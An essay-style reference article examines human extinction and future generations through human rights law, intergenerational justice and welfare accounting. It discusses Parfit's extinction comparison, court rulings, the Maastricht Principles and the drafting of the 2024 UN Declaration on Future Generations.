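# Human extinction and future generations in human rights law, theories of justice and welfare accounting

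## What extinction would take away and three ways of counting it

Human extinction means that no humans remain alive and none come into existence afterwards. For most of Western history, people thought this was impossible. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, traces the belief to two sources. The first was the Great Chain of Being, which pictured creation as complete and perfect, so that no kind of creature could ever disappear. The second was Christian teaching about the end of the world, which promised believers eternal life and ruled out a planet that carried on without people. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christian belief began to decline among the educated soon after. Philosophers have worked systematically through a range of views on what would be bad about extinction only since about 2015.

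Three bodies of thought address that question. Human rights law covers what each person can claim, chiefly from states. Theories of justice between generations cover what people living at different times owe one another. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and many of its supporters argue for it by estimating how much well-being different futures would contain. Killing everyone alive is a grave harm on all three views, which differ mainly on the people who would have lived afterwards.

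### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophes with survivors

Scientists call a species extinct when its last member has died. Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that, by this definition, humanity ends with the last *Homo sapiens*, just as the dodo ended with the last dodo.

Some philosophers want a wider definition of extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that our descendants might evolve into a different species, or that artificial minds with our intelligence and capacity for feeling might replace us, and that neither change need be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She therefore considers a definition that covers all intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth. She adds the word "premature" because the heat death of the universe will inevitably end humanity. Torres warns that, under the wider definition, machines could replace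 *Homo sapiens* within decades without "human extinction" having occurred. Two people who both say they oppose extinction could then want opposite things. To avoid that confusion, "extinction" is used here in the narrow biological sense.

Existential risk is a broader idea than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a definition in *Existential Risks* (2002) that covers both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The second outcome can leave billions of people alive. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

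Some sources use "existential risk" more narrowly, to mean only potential human extinction. The US Congress did so in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), writing for the research organisation RAND, do the same. Here the term has Bostrom's broader meaning.

A catastrophe with survivors differs from extinction, however many people it kills. The usual term is "global catastrophic risk", which has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposal that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.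 ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, but still thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

The boundary is not always clear. Finneron-Burns imagines a disaster that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population. Strictly, humanity is not yet extinct. She doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would find this much comfort, so the existence of survivors matters less than whether they can recover.

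### Three parts of the loss

Extinction through a catastrophe would bring several losses at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

The first is the deaths of the roughly eight billion people now alive, with whatever pain and terror comes before. But as Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity carries on, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems to differ in that it would leave no survivors.

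Extinction would take away, among other things, the future of what living people care about. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent, and many would lose their reasons for doing what they now do. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and its value lies in sparing large numbers of people over a long time, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid would have much less reason to continue. The same goes for reforming an institution or keeping up a tradition. People cheerfully take up such work knowing that they will not live to see it finished, but it would lose its point if everyone else were to die soon after them.

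Scheffler acknowledges that these are conjectures about how people would react. His argument also depends on the claim, which some will reject, that things other than a person's own experiences can matter to that person. If only experience counts, an asteroid that nobody foresees ends people's projects when it kills them but does not spoil those projects.

Extinction would also prevent the lives that would have followed. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Torres cites, estimated that another 10 million years of humanity could mean 500 trillion people. Future generations are people who do not yet exist but will, so children now alive are not among them. Possible people would exist under some choices but not under others. If humanity dies out tomorrow, there will be no future generations, and the 500 trillion will be possible people who never exist. One of the oldest disputes in this area is whether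 it makes sense to speak of a "loss" when nobody exists to suffer it. Torres marks the divide by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process with its deaths and suffering, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think everything bad about extinction lies in the process, while others think most of it lies in the state.

Members of the public seem to recognise all three parts. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those dying. These reasons match the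 three parts only roughly, because a person who mentions a duty to future generations may be thinking of grandchildren they expect to have, and not of trillions of possible people.

### Entitlements, shares and totals

Someone who thinks in terms of rights asks of any disaster whose entitlement was violated and who violated it. The person with the entitlement is the right-holder, and the state or other party that must respect it is the duty-bearer. Both are easy to identify when soldiers shoot a villager. When an asteroid hits, the victims are still easy to identify, but an asteroid has no duties, so a lawyer would have to ask whether some government knew of the danger and had a duty to act. Extinction raises the same two questions, and the harder one is who, besides the people alive at the time, could count as a right-holder.

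Theorists of justice ask whether the distribution of things worth having, such as income, opportunity, safety and a say in decisions, is fair to those who have less. When they compare generations, they consider what each one uses up and what it passes on. Tonn and Tonn (2025) report in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* that the political philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society must concern itself with the benefits and opportunities of at least the next two generations. A distribution needs recipients, so a theorist who applies this approach to extinction must decide how to treat a generation that may never exist.

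The welfare approach counts the total well-being the world would lose, where well-being means how good a life is for the person who lives it. In its simplest form, the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it. Whether anyone is to blame does not affect the total, so a war and an asteroid that kill the same people and leave the same future empty count as equal losses. Philosophers call a theory of which outcomes are better than others an axiology, and Mogensen works with one that reflects no particular individual's perspective.

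These three questions rest on a distinction between wronging someone and making the world worse. Wronging a person means violating a claim that person holds. Making the world worse means bringing about a worse outcome, whether or not anyone has grounds for complaint. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the difference with an earthquake that kills thousands, which is bad in a sense that matters morally even though nobody has acted badly. An act can also wrong someone without making the outcome worse. A surgeon who secretly takes a kidney from a sleeping patient to save a stranger may raise total well-being but still wrongs the patient.

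Philosophers disagree about how closely making things worse is connected to acting wrongly. Mogensen assumes that the goodness of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, but not that it settles the matter. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) accepts a tighter link, at least provisionally, and infers "is wrong" from "makes things worse" and vice versa. The link is especially open to question for future people, because a choice that worsens future conditions may also determine who comes to exist, so that no one ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Because the two ideas are distinct, someone can hold that the absence of later people after extinction makes the world far worse but wrongs none of them.

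### Parfit's comparison and three test cases

The best-known attempt to separate the parts of the loss comes from the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asks his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that each is worse than the one before, so he asks which of the two differences is greater. He believes most people would say the difference between peace and the 99% war. If deaths are the measure, they are right, since with today's population the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the 100% war about 80 million more.

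Parfit thinks that the second step is "very much greater" because of the time that lies ahead. The Earth will stay inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up less than a second. A war that killed everybody would end that history, which might continue after a war that killed 99% of people.

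Parfit expects two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who care about the sum of happiness, would point to the vast reduction in how much happiness there could ever be. Others see little value in the mere sum and care instead about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world community. They would say that the highest achievements in these areas lie in future centuries. Parfit's conclusion therefore does not require adding up happiness, but it does require putting great weight on what would have happened afterwards. Someone who thinks all the badness lies in the dying will not accept it. Torres draws the contrast as two curves, with the badness shooting up when the last person dies for Parfit and levelling off for his opponents.

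Parfit guessed well about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of his question to over two thousand people, with 80% killed in place of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of a British sample and 19% of an American one thought the step from 80% killed to extinction was the greater difference. Among Oxford students, 37% did. The answers varied a good deal with the wording. The British figure rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a wonderful future for the survivors' descendants. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate suffering and neglect what comes later. That seems right, but the 77% figure needs some caution. The same text also told participants that extinction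 would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we cannot tell whether the missing people or the missing culture changed their minds.

Three cases, two of them adapted from Parfit, keep the parts of the loss apart:

- Case A: a catastrophe kills 99% of people, and the survivors recover.
- Case B: a catastrophe kills everyone.
- Case C: everyone alive lives a full life, but no one has children.

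Parfit's reasoning depends on the survivors in case A recovering, though he does not spell this out. If they dwindled away over a generation or two, nearly all of the same future would be lost. With recovery, cases A and B differ modestly in the number of deaths but enormously in what follows.

Case C is useful because it removes the early deaths, which case B mixes with the other losses, and keeps the empty future. Philosophers have used similar cases for decades. In one by Jonathan Glover, which Roberts discusses, everyone takes a pill that makes their own life as good as it can be and also makes them infertile. In Roberts's illustrative numbers, each living person has a welfare of 10 with the pill and 8 if many people refuse it, and refusing brings a great many more people into existence, each also at 10. Nobody who ever lives is worse off because of the pill. If taking it still makes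 things worse, the reason must involve the people who never come to exist, or something other than anyone's welfare. Humanity could also die out more slowly, without a pill and without anyone being killed. Tonn and Tonn point out that this would eventually happen if the world's fertility rate, about 2.2 children per woman in 2024, fell below the replacement level of 2.1 and never recovered.

It is less clear whether case C also spares people's projects. Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. No one in it need die early, but Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would sink into apathy and despair, and he suspects that people might enjoy even a novel or a good meal less. If he is right, the phrase "a full life" assumes more than it seems to. Either people in case C have found a way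 to live well without successors, or their lives are long but not otherwise full.

The case also leaves open why there are no children. Forced sterilisation would affect the living in a way that a shared free choice would not, which would confuse the comparison, so the clearest version is one in which nobody is forced. Schubert and colleagues tested something close to the forced version, a catastrophe that leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. In Britain, 47% thought the second step, from 80% to 100%, was the greater, double the share in the original question. In the United States, 29% did, up from 19%, but the rise fell just short of statistical significance.

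## Human rights law and the survival of humanity

In case B, where a catastrophe kills everyone, a human rights lawyer can object on the basis of the right to life, which every living person has. A state that killed everyone would violate that right for about eight billion people. This is probably the least controversial objection to extinction, because it holds whether or not the people who would have lived later matter.

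The right to life appears in article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that forbids states to take life arbitrarily. According to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, the treaty has 172 parties, including every nuclear-armed country except China, which has signed but not ratified it. The main guide to article 6 is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty. The Committee's comments do not bind states, but courts often rely on them.

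The Human Rights Committee calls the right to life the supreme right, which no state may suspend even in a war or emergency that threatens the life of the nation. States must not only refrain from killing but also protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. This is especially important for extinction, because nobody would be left to complain afterwards.

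Article 6 forbids only arbitrary killing, so a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy soldier in war does not breach it. But the committee decides whether a killing is arbitrary partly by asking whether it was necessary and proportionate. An attack that killed everyone, including the attackers' own people, could hardly be proportionate to any aim.

### From a right to a claim

A legal claim requires more than a right. Suppose a state-run laboratory is making a virus easier to transmit, with a one in ten thousand chance each year of a leak that kills everyone. A woman in a neighbouring country wants an international human rights body to stop the work. She must show that she holds a right, that some state owes her a duty, and that she falls within that state's jurisdiction. She must also show that the danger is foreseeable and usually imminent, that the state's conduct would cause the harm, that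 she counts as a victim, and that the body can order a useful remedy.

She clearly holds the right, and because the laboratory belongs to a state, that state is the duty-bearer. If a private company ran it, she would have to argue that the state had failed to supervise the company. In such cases the Human Rights Committee asks states to take reasonable measures that do not burden them disproportionately, a standard that leaves much open to dispute. The duty-bearer is hardest to identify when many states create a danger together, as in an arms race, because each can blame the others.

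Jurisdiction is a problem because she lives abroad. The Human Rights Committee extends a state's duty to people elsewhere if its activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", and a leak that killed everyone might well qualify. The European Court of Human Rights is stricter. In 2024 it rejected a climate complaint by six young people in Portugal against Portugal and 32 other countries, partly because it found that the other countries had no jurisdiction over them. An extinction case could easily avoid this problem, because the virus also threatens the laboratory's neighbours, and if one of them won the same case, the ruling would protect everybody.

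The requirement that a risk be imminent is a more serious obstacle. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press book on the environmental rights of future generations says judges use it to decide who may complain, when a state must act and whether the state would be the cause. Usually the risk must be specific, linked directly to the state and about to materialise. Some courts have relaxed the last requirement. In *Urgenda*, the case that forced the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, the Dutch Supreme Court held that an "immediate" risk is one that directly threatens the people concerned, even if it may materialise only in the longer term. Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025) cite that passage with approval in their *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*.

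*Urgenda* helps with dangers that are far off, but less with unlikely ones. The woman's chance of dying from a leak is one in ten thousand a year, a little below the average person's chance of dying on the roads. The Human Rights Committee does think states should address pervasive traffic accidents, but nobody takes that to mean closing the roads. Someone who adds up lives would count an average of 800,000 deaths a year, plus the loss of everyone who would have come later. That total has no obvious place in a claim by one person. A sympathetic judge could still consider it when deciding which precautions are reasonable, since a burden that would be disproportionate for protecting one life may be trivial for protecting eight billion.

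Causation might be easier to show for a single laboratory than for climate change, to which nearly everyone contributes. A claim would still be difficult because the harm has not happened yet and something might prevent it. Ioane Teitiota, whom New Zealand had sent back to Kiribati, argued that rising seas would make the islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee replied in 2020 that this left time for Kiribati and other countries to act, if necessary by relocating people. A state could similarly argue that there was still time to develop a vaccine against a pathogen that threatened humanity.

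The woman must also be a victim, which normally means that the danger affects her personally. Basson and colleagues discuss a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia over flooding and erosion. Australia argued that the Islanders were complaining about possible future effects. They replied that this reasoning would force them to wait until they had lost their land and culture. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee accepted them as victims because serious effects had already begun, and it found that Australia had violated their rights to home, family life and culture, but not their right to life. A virus still in its freezer has affected no one. It also threatens everyone equally, so no one can show that it singles them out.

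The usual remedies for a violation would be useless after extinction, because there would be no one to compensate, no court to order payment and no state to pay. Only an order to stop the work beforehand could help. A claim for such an order is conceivable because the Human Rights Committee accepts that a state can breach the right to life before anyone dies. But according to the *Introduction*, nobody can litigate at the international level on behalf of people not yet born, even with strong evidence that a state's actions will harm their rights.

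### Rulings on nuclear weapons and climate change

No major court has decided a case about extinction itself, but several have considered what protection the law gives to people not yet born. Future people might hold rights, which someone could enforce for them, or states might have duties that benefit them without giving them any claim. For example, a ban on poisoning a river protects people who will fish there in a century, even if none of them has a legal right today.

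In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice answered the UN General Assembly's question about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court agreed that the right to life still applies in wartime, but held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. It said that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, and that they are a serious danger to future generations because radiation can damage food, the sea and human genes.

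The International Court of Justice concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. The court added that it could not conclude definitively whether using the weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

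This is an uncomfortable conclusion, since the survival of one state matters much less than the survival of civilisation. The reservation makes more sense for a limited strike than for a war that kills everyone, and I see no reason to think the judges would have excused such a war.

Still, they did not expressly say that the reservation excludes it. Basson and colleagues cite the opinion as recognising that states' obligations extend to future people. That is fair if it means that judges must consider harm to later generations when they apply existing rules, but the opinion gives those generations no claim of their own.

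The Human Rights Committee took a firmer line in 2018, when it called the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life, with no exception for a state in danger of destruction. It also told states to stop developing and stockpiling these weapons and to destroy those they have, though "in accordance with their international obligations", which gives nuclear-armed states some leeway. The committee described environmental damage as a threat to the ability of "present and future generations to enjoy the right to life". This most naturally means that future people will have the right once they exist, and that we can endanger it now. The committee did not say that anyone can bring a claim for them today.

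In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said more explicitly that neither unborn people nor future generations as a whole currently hold fundamental rights. A group of mostly young people had challenged a climate law that set emission limits only up to 2030. They won because the law allowed so much pollution before 2030 that drastic restrictions on their own freedom would probably have to follow. The German constitution also requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations in mind, although no one holds a corresponding right. Basson and colleagues report that the court took this duty to mean leaving those foundations in a state that spares later generations extreme sacrifices.

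In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous advisory opinion that called climate change an existential problem of planetary proportions. The court held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that people need a healthy environment to enjoy other human rights. It also accepted that a claimant can show causation for climate damage, though the link is looser than for local pollution. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' obligations, and regarded people now alive as trustees for those who follow. Here too, future people benefit from states' duties but have no enforceable rights.

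The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its own climate opinion, published the same month. It recognised a right to a healthy climate, which it said protects a collective interest of present and future generations. That comes closer to making future people right-holders, though as members of humanity and not as individuals with separate claims. A narrow majority also held that the ban on irreversible damage to the ecosystem that sustains life is a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may opt out of, like the ban on genocide. Of all these rulings, this one is the most directly relevant to extinction, because it covers the destruction of the conditions that human life depends on.

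### The Maastricht Principles

The judges in these cases were thinking of people who will live in a hotter or more radioactive world. The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) go furthest in giving such people rights outright. Experts rather than states wrote them. The law professor Sandra Liebenberg chaired the drafting group, and 58 people endorsed the text in a personal capacity, many of them current or former UN rapporteurs and members of UN human rights committees. The drafters say they are both clarifying and developing existing law, and it is not always easy to tell which they are doing.

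The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist" and will inherit the Earth. UN member states adopted much the same definition in their 2024 Declaration on Future Generations. We cannot name any of these people, but Basson and colleagues argue that we can still owe duties to a class of them, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180.

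Under the Maastricht Principles, future people have the same human rights as living people, and most of the obstacles in the laboratory case become smaller. A state's duties would cover any situation in which its conduct has foreseeable effects on human rights, now or later. Future people would count as victims if they faced a substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk of a violation, and representatives could go to court for them. The state would be in breach from the moment it failed to act, even if the victims were born a century later.

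The Maastricht Principles forbid discounting, which means giving less weight to a benefit or harm because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death a hundred years from now counts about a twentieth as much as a death today. The Principles class this as discrimination against future generations because it values their lives less than ours.

The rule on precaution matters most for extinction. It calls for a strong approach when conduct threatens "irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life". The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead, and it grows with the scale of the threat and the difficulty of undoing the damage. Because extinction cannot be undone, the laboratory would have to meet the heaviest burden. Basson and colleagues add that no calculation of cost-effectiveness can override the need for precaution when human rights are at risk.

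That rule is very demanding, and it could defeat its own purpose. Research on dangerous viruses may cause a pandemic, but it may also produce the vaccine that stops one. If both the research and a ban on it carry some chance of catastrophe, a government cannot choose between them by applying a rule against taking that chance. It would have to compare the two risks, which is close to the sort of calculation that Basson and colleagues want to exclude.

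The Maastricht Principles also recognise no right to be born, including for embryos or fetuses, and no obligation on anyone to give birth. Basson and colleagues explain that the rights belong to people who will exist, not to people who "necessarily ought to exist". They insist on this because a government could otherwise invoke future generations to restrict abortion or contraception.

The resulting rights protect whoever comes to exist but do not require that anyone does. If a state buries waste that leaks in 2150 and makes everyone then alive ill, it has violated the rights of billions of people who are not yet born. The same is true if the leak kills them all, since they will have existed and had a right to life. But the generations that would have followed them never exist, so the definition leaves them out. The odd result is that a state that makes the Earth barely habitable for a thousand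 years may wrong far more people than one that makes it uninhabitable at once.

The rule on precaution makes this less troubling in practice. A government deciding whether to bury the waste does not know that humanity will end in 2150. It has every reason to expect people after that date and must plan for them, and it could hardly defend a reckless plan by arguing that it might leave nobody to complain. But this only gives the government a reason not to endanger people who are likely to exist, not a reason to ensure that they will.

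### Postericide and the existing crimes

Human rights law mainly binds states, while international criminal law punishes individuals. In *Endangering humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime, "postericide". A person would commit it through intentional or reckless systematic conduct fit to bring about near human extinction. She argues that the scale and severity of the danger justify a new offence, and that the moral purposes of international criminal law support it.

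The two closest existing crimes are genocide and extermination. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide, and the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lists extermination among crimes against humanity.

| Crime | Whom the conduct must threaten | State of mind | Must anyone die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | A national, ethnic, racial or religious group | Intent to destroy the group as such | No, preventing births can be enough |
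| Extermination | A civilian population, as part of a widespread or systematic attack | Intent and knowledge | Yes |
| Postericide, as McKinnon proposes it | Present and future people | Intent or recklessness | No, the danger is enough |

The crime of genocide is a poor fit for human extinction. It protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and humanity as a whole is none of these. Someone who set out to kill everyone would destroy every such group, but a prosecutor would struggle to show an intent to destroy any of them "as such", because the killer would not have chosen the victims for their nationality or religion. The crime of extermination fits better. A leader who deliberately launched a nuclear war against the world's cities would be attacking civilians on a vast scale, and a prosecutor would not need to show hatred of any group.

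The gap mostly concerns people who risk extinction without wanting it. The head of a careless laboratory is not attacking anyone, and recklessness is not normally enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. Extermination also requires deaths, and after an extinction no court would be left to try the case. An endangerment offence, like drunk driving, allows prosecution while there are still people to protect. McKinnon also does not have to treat people who never exist as victims, because the crime is complete once the danger exists, when we still expect later generations to be born.

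The main difficulty with postericide is deciding what it covers. A court would need to say how likely conduct must be to cause near-extinction before it counts as "fit" to do so, and experts disagree widely about such probabilities. On a broad reading, every leader who keeps a large nuclear arsenal ready to launch might be guilty. Some people would welcome that, but those leaders' states would be very unlikely to sign the treaty.

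### Cases A, B and C

In case A, a catastrophe kills 99% of people and the survivors recover. If a state caused the catastrophe, or failed to take reasonable steps against a danger it could foresee, it violated the right to life of everyone who died. The survivors would also have claims for lost homes, food and health. Under the Maastricht Principles, their descendants would have claims too, for as long as the damage lasted.

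Case B adds the deaths of the remaining 1%, so on a count of violated rights to life it is only slightly worse. But the descendants who would have had claims in case A would never exist in case B, so A could end up with more victims. Few human rights lawyers would conclude that A is worse, and they do not have to, because their task is to decide whether conduct is lawful, not to rank outcomes. Causing either catastrophe would be unlawful. They also have a reason to guard harder against B, under the rule that precautions must grow with irreversibility. However, the rights themselves do not reflect the gap that Parfit saw between the two cases.

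In case C, everyone lives a full life and no one has children. Whether this violates human rights depends on how it comes about. If a government sterilised people by force, it would violate the rights of each of them. It might also commit genocide if it meant to destroy particular peoples by preventing births, since Basson and colleagues accept that such groups have a collective right against this. If everyone freely chose not to have children, this would violate no one's rights, even though humanity would end, as in case B. A government that tried to prevent this by forcing people to have children would violate their rights.

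## The 2024 UN Declaration on Future Generations

Governments adopted their own text on future generations, the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. It is the second annex to *The Pact for the Future* (2024), in which states promised 56 actions on subjects from poverty to outer space. Seven countries backed a last-minute Russian amendment, which failed. The Declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding, so nobody can take a government to court for ignoring it.

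The declaration has a preamble followed by 32 paragraphs: ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions for carrying them out. States pledged, among other things, to settle conflicts peacefully, eradicate poverty, protect the environment, provide universal health coverage and respect the rights of Indigenous Peoples. They also promised to plan further ahead, with better forecasting and closer coordination between ministries.

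Most of these pledges would benefit people now alive. States justify this in the preamble by calling investment in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law the most effective way to safeguard future generations. That seems right for problems that one generation hands on to the next, such as poverty or public debt. It is less convincing for a danger like the state laboratory in the previous section. A peaceful country with excellent schools and hospitals could still run that laboratory, and the small chance of a fatal leak would not show up in its social statistics. Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft*, written during the negotiations, similarly complained that most of the commitments were like motherhood and apple pie, desirable but with little bearing on existential threats to future generations.

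### People who will inherit the planet

States defined future generations as those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", which assumes that someone will inherit it. A commitment to people defined this way need not include a commitment to ensure that they exist. Similarly, if a couple promise to leave the family house to their grandchildren in good repair, they break the promise if they let the roof rot, but not if no grandchildren are ever born, because they promised only to look after the house.

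A more generous reader could reply that a catastrophe that killed everyone would break the promise too. I think that is correct, but the pledge to ensure "the opportunity for future generations to thrive" gives only the same limited protection as the Maastricht Principles. A government that caused such a catastrophe (case B) would break the pledge on peace and many others. If everyone freely decided to have no children (case C), it is hard to find a pledge that anyone would have broken.

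States came closest to case C in paragraph 20, on population. They promised to cooperate on "rapid population growth, declining birth rates and ageing populations", taking into account the needs and interests of present and future generations. They treated both growth and decline as trends that governments must manage, and took no position on whether it would be better for more people to exist.

The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the Declaration. The same leaders adopted the Pact at the same meeting, and it is much more alarming. In its second paragraph they warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Later they say that nuclear war could pose an existential threat to humanity, and that some global challenges could overwhelm and threaten all of humanity. They do not define "existential", so we cannot tell whether they meant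 extinction or Bostrom's broader idea. The outcome they describe in the second paragraph is "persistent crisis and breakdown", in which people would still be alive.

The annex contains no weapons policy, perhaps because the Pact already has a chapter on peace and security in which states recommit to eliminating nuclear weapons. But the Pact doesn't connect existential risk to future generations either. It describes existential risk as a threat to "humanity", and future generations as having needs and interests that governments must balance against those of people alive today. It never suggests that an existential risk is worse because it could prevent future generations from existing.

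Their priorities also differ from those of someone who counts total well-being. They call poverty "the greatest global challenge", which such a person could hardly accept if there were a real chance of everyone dying. The Pact's main provision on very large disasters, action 54, covers "complex global shocks" that harm a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. It asks the Secretary-General to consider how the UN could respond better. A better response might help a great deal in case A, where 1% of people survive and recover, but not in case B, where there would be no UN left to respond.

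### From rights to opportunities

The first public draft gave future generations rights. The UN ambassadors of Jamaica and the Netherlands, who led the negotiations, circulated the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) on 26 March. According to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the ambassadors based the draft on comments that states had sent in February. It mentioned the rights of future generations three times, in a principle on prosperity, a pledge on health, and a promise to "respect, protect and fulfill" their needs, interests and rights. Human rights lawyers use those three verbs to describe what a state owes to a right-holder.

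Three revisions followed. States held a first reading in mid-May, and the ambassadors issued the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) on 31 May. *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) came out in early July and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) in mid-August. The wording on prosperity and health changed as follows.

| Version | What states would secure for future generations: prosperity | Health |
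|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | Their "rights" to thrive | Their "rights" to the highest standard of health |
| First revision, May | Their "ability" to thrive | The "same right" to health |
| Second revision, July | Their "opportunity" to thrive | The "right of future generations" to health |
| Third revision, August | Their "opportunity" to thrive | Well-being, alongside a right to health with no named holder |
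| Adopted text, September | Their "opportunity" to thrive | As in the third revision |

The first revision removed the third mention of rights and left only "needs and interests", a phrase already used throughout most of the zero draft. An earlier United Nations issues paper by the same negotiators had also referred to the interests of future generations. The negotiators therefore removed a few passages about rights from a text that mostly used other language. Unlike a right, whose holder can demand what it protects, an opportunity is something others may or may not provide, although states did write that it "must be ensured".

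The public record does not show why the word was removed. In their letter introducing the second revision (2024), the ambassadors wrote only that they had written the text to reflect what member states had said. They did not say which states objected to rights for future generations, or why. The talks were hard to follow from outside. In *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1*, Surasky (2024) reported that people were calling the summit negotiations the least participatory and transparent of any UN conference in 30 years.

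Eco-Business's *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* quotes Surya Deva, the UN special rapporteur on the right to development, who called the draft declaration problematic because it "does not use the language of rights". But this way of writing about the future is common. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2024), which brings together the heads of UN agencies, had observed that people usually express duties to the future as responsibilities of the living, and as what we owe our children and grandchildren. It connected this with the tendency to care less about people the further away in time they are.

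Several other edits bear on extinction:

- The zero draft stated that our conduct today will affect future generations "exponentially". This was the nearest any version came to the idea that the future matters because of its sheer size, and it disappeared in the third revision.
- The zero draft also repeated the classic formula for sustainable development, which is to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. From the first revision onwards, states promised instead to establish "a more prosperous foundation" for future generations. That sounds more ambitious, but it drops the explicit warning against leaving them worse placed.
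- The third revision added a pledge to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons", which the final text lacks. The Pact contains the same goal, so this deletion matters less than it might seem.

The ambassadors had hoped to finish with the third revision. Under their August letter (2024), the text would count as agreed unless states objected by 16 August. Some delegations and one group of states objected. A later post on the blog that carried Surasky's analysis, also titled *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), reported that the new version of 9 September left 16 paragraphs unchanged after states had commented on them, and described consensus as distant. Leaders adopted the Declaration within two weeks.

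Keeping the word "rights" would have helped some future people, at least on paper. People made ill by badly buried waste in 2150, for example, could have cited a document in which governments recognised their right to health. But it would have done nothing for people who never exist. The zero draft also defined future generations as those who are "yet to come" and will eventually inherit the planet, so the text assumed from the start that there would be future people.

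### UNESCO's 1997 Declaration

States had gone further in November 1997, when the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. Its preamble warns that the existence of humankind is under threat. Article 3 says that present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for human dignity.

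The 2024 Declaration assumes that humanity will continue, whereas article 3 of the 1997 text makes this an aim. A catastrophe that killed everyone would defeat that aim, and so would a peaceful, universal decision to have no children. The 1997 text therefore gives governments a reason to care about case C, while human rights law and the 2024 text do not. The 1997 text does not say that anyone would be wronged if humanity ended, and it does not need to, because article 3 describes a responsibility of the living and names no right-holder.

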